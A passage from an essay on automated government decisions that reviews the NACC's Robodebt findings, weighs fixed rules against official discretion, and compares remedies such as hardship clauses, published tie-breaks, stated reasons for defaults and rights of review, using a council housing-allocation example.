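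The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. Two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not, according to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. One misled officials who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and the other misled the ombudsman in 2017, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called for stronger regulation of automated decisions. The NACC made no recommendations, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

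Most of what went wrong in Robodebt was faulty arithmetic, unlawful action and dishonesty, so it is weak evidence that incomplete rankings cause harm. The only relevant part is its default, which put the burden of proof on the claimant when the records didn't settle whether there was a debt. Raso and Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy*, point out that people who receive automatic debt notices have to prove that they owe nothing, often without knowing why the system flagged them. A designer can make the same mistake when the doubt is about values, by choosing the default that burdens the office least.

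### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules protect people from officials' informal codes as well as from chance. Zouridis and colleagues recall that Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants because women were supposed to be able to sew their own clothes. The officials did this under their own informal codes, without a statute requiring it. A rule giving every student the same amount would have prevented the unequal grants.

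Discretion can also make the outcome of a claim depend on who hears it. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one US disability benefits office. The share of claims they granted ranged from less than 10% to more than 90%. Differences in the strength of the claims they heard are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Other studies suggest that certain Black applicants tended to receive less favourable decisions than white applicants.

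Coglianese argues that well-designed automated systems could reduce such differences and leave fewer opportunities for corruption and favouritism. Because programmers need precise goals, he also expects automation to increase demand for clearer statutes. That would help the council if lawmakers or councillors set the weight on a missing bedroom. If they don't, someone still has to set it, and that may be a programmer.

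Equal treatment is only a partial defence of fixed rules. If the council gives every household 4 points per missing bedroom, it treats all applicants by the same standard, but it may also repeat the same questionable priority in every close case. A rule that a programmer can predict perfectly may also surprise a claimant whose income changes during the year. In answers to parliament, the Dutch state secretary Eelco Eerenberg acknowledged that people don't always know where they stand with allowances, and said that some may work less or not apply at all as a result.

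These arguments support rules for the many cases where people agree on what matters. They also support a rule for choosing between incomparable claims, since officials left to decide for themselves could differ as the disability judges did. They don't support a rule that leaves out an important value.

### What each remedy costs

An office can keep fixed rules and still reduce the harm they do, but the remedies help different people and have different costs.

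| Remedy | What it can correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardship clause | A result far harsher than the rule's purpose requires | Staff time and less equal treatment |
| Published tie-break | A hidden or changing way of settling close cases | Opportunities to game the rule |
| Reasons for the default | A default that nobody has defended | Time to justify it, and exposure to challenge |
| Right to review | Errors in facts, and rules applied wrongly | Delay, and unequal access to help |

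A *hardship clause* lets officials depart from a rule when its effects would be disproportionate. It would have suited the Dutch recoveries, because officials could have reduced one family's debt without taking anything from another family. It is less suitable for the flat, because an exception for the Owens would take the flat from the Khans. Officials may use a broad clause as unevenly as the disability judges granted claims, while a narrow clause may exclude the cases that nobody foresaw. The office can limit both problems by publishing anonymous examples of the exceptions it grants and refuses.

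*Published tie-breaks* are the easiest remedy for competing claims. The council could announce that it groups households into fixed bands by points and, within each band, gives priority to the household that has waited longest. The bands should be fixed because treating any two households within two points of each other as tied could create a cycle, as with small differences in survival. But publishing the rule also lets people adjust their applications to it, which is harmless if they apply earlier but not if they exaggerate a medical condition.

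Under *reasons for the default*, the office should explain why it favours one value when its criteria don't settle the case. Coglianese thinks agencies could meet existing American requirements by explaining in general terms how an algorithm works and showing that it performs as designed. That may be enough for a program that estimates a claimant's income, but the Owens still wouldn't know why medical need outweighed overcrowding. The council would need to add something like "we put illness first because poor housing can make it permanently worse", which residents could then dispute. Writing this once for each default takes little work, but copying it into every letter wouldn't show that anyone had considered the family's case.

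A *right to review* costs more and helps only people who can use it. One widow told SBS that she received a Robodebt letter for A$3,000, tried to reach a legal centre, gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed money to pay. Free legal help and a pause on debt collection would make review more useful to people like her. Reviewers also need the power to question the rule's result. Zouridis and colleagues note that the detailed regulations that make automation possible leave judges little discretion, so an appeal may only confirm that the program followed its instructions.

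Coglianese proposes a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Software could make the decision, while an official listens to the claimant and helps with the process. This keeps decisions consistent, and the Dutch parents' preference for the slower route suggests that people value being heard. But an official who can't change the decision offers little to someone facing a ruinous debt. In such cases the official should at least be able to suspend the decision and refer it to a colleague with authority to make an exception.

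Offices can reserve this attention for decisions that hurt people. Raso and Adelmant describe a Canadian system that automatically approves some low-risk tourist visa applications and sends the rest to an official. A benefits office could likewise let software grant claims but require a person to approve every refusal or demand for repayment. Fewer people would then be harmed without anyone having considered their case, but the office would need more staff, and everyone the software doesn't approve would wait longer for an answer. This wouldn't work for the flat, because granting it to the Khans also means refusing the Owens.
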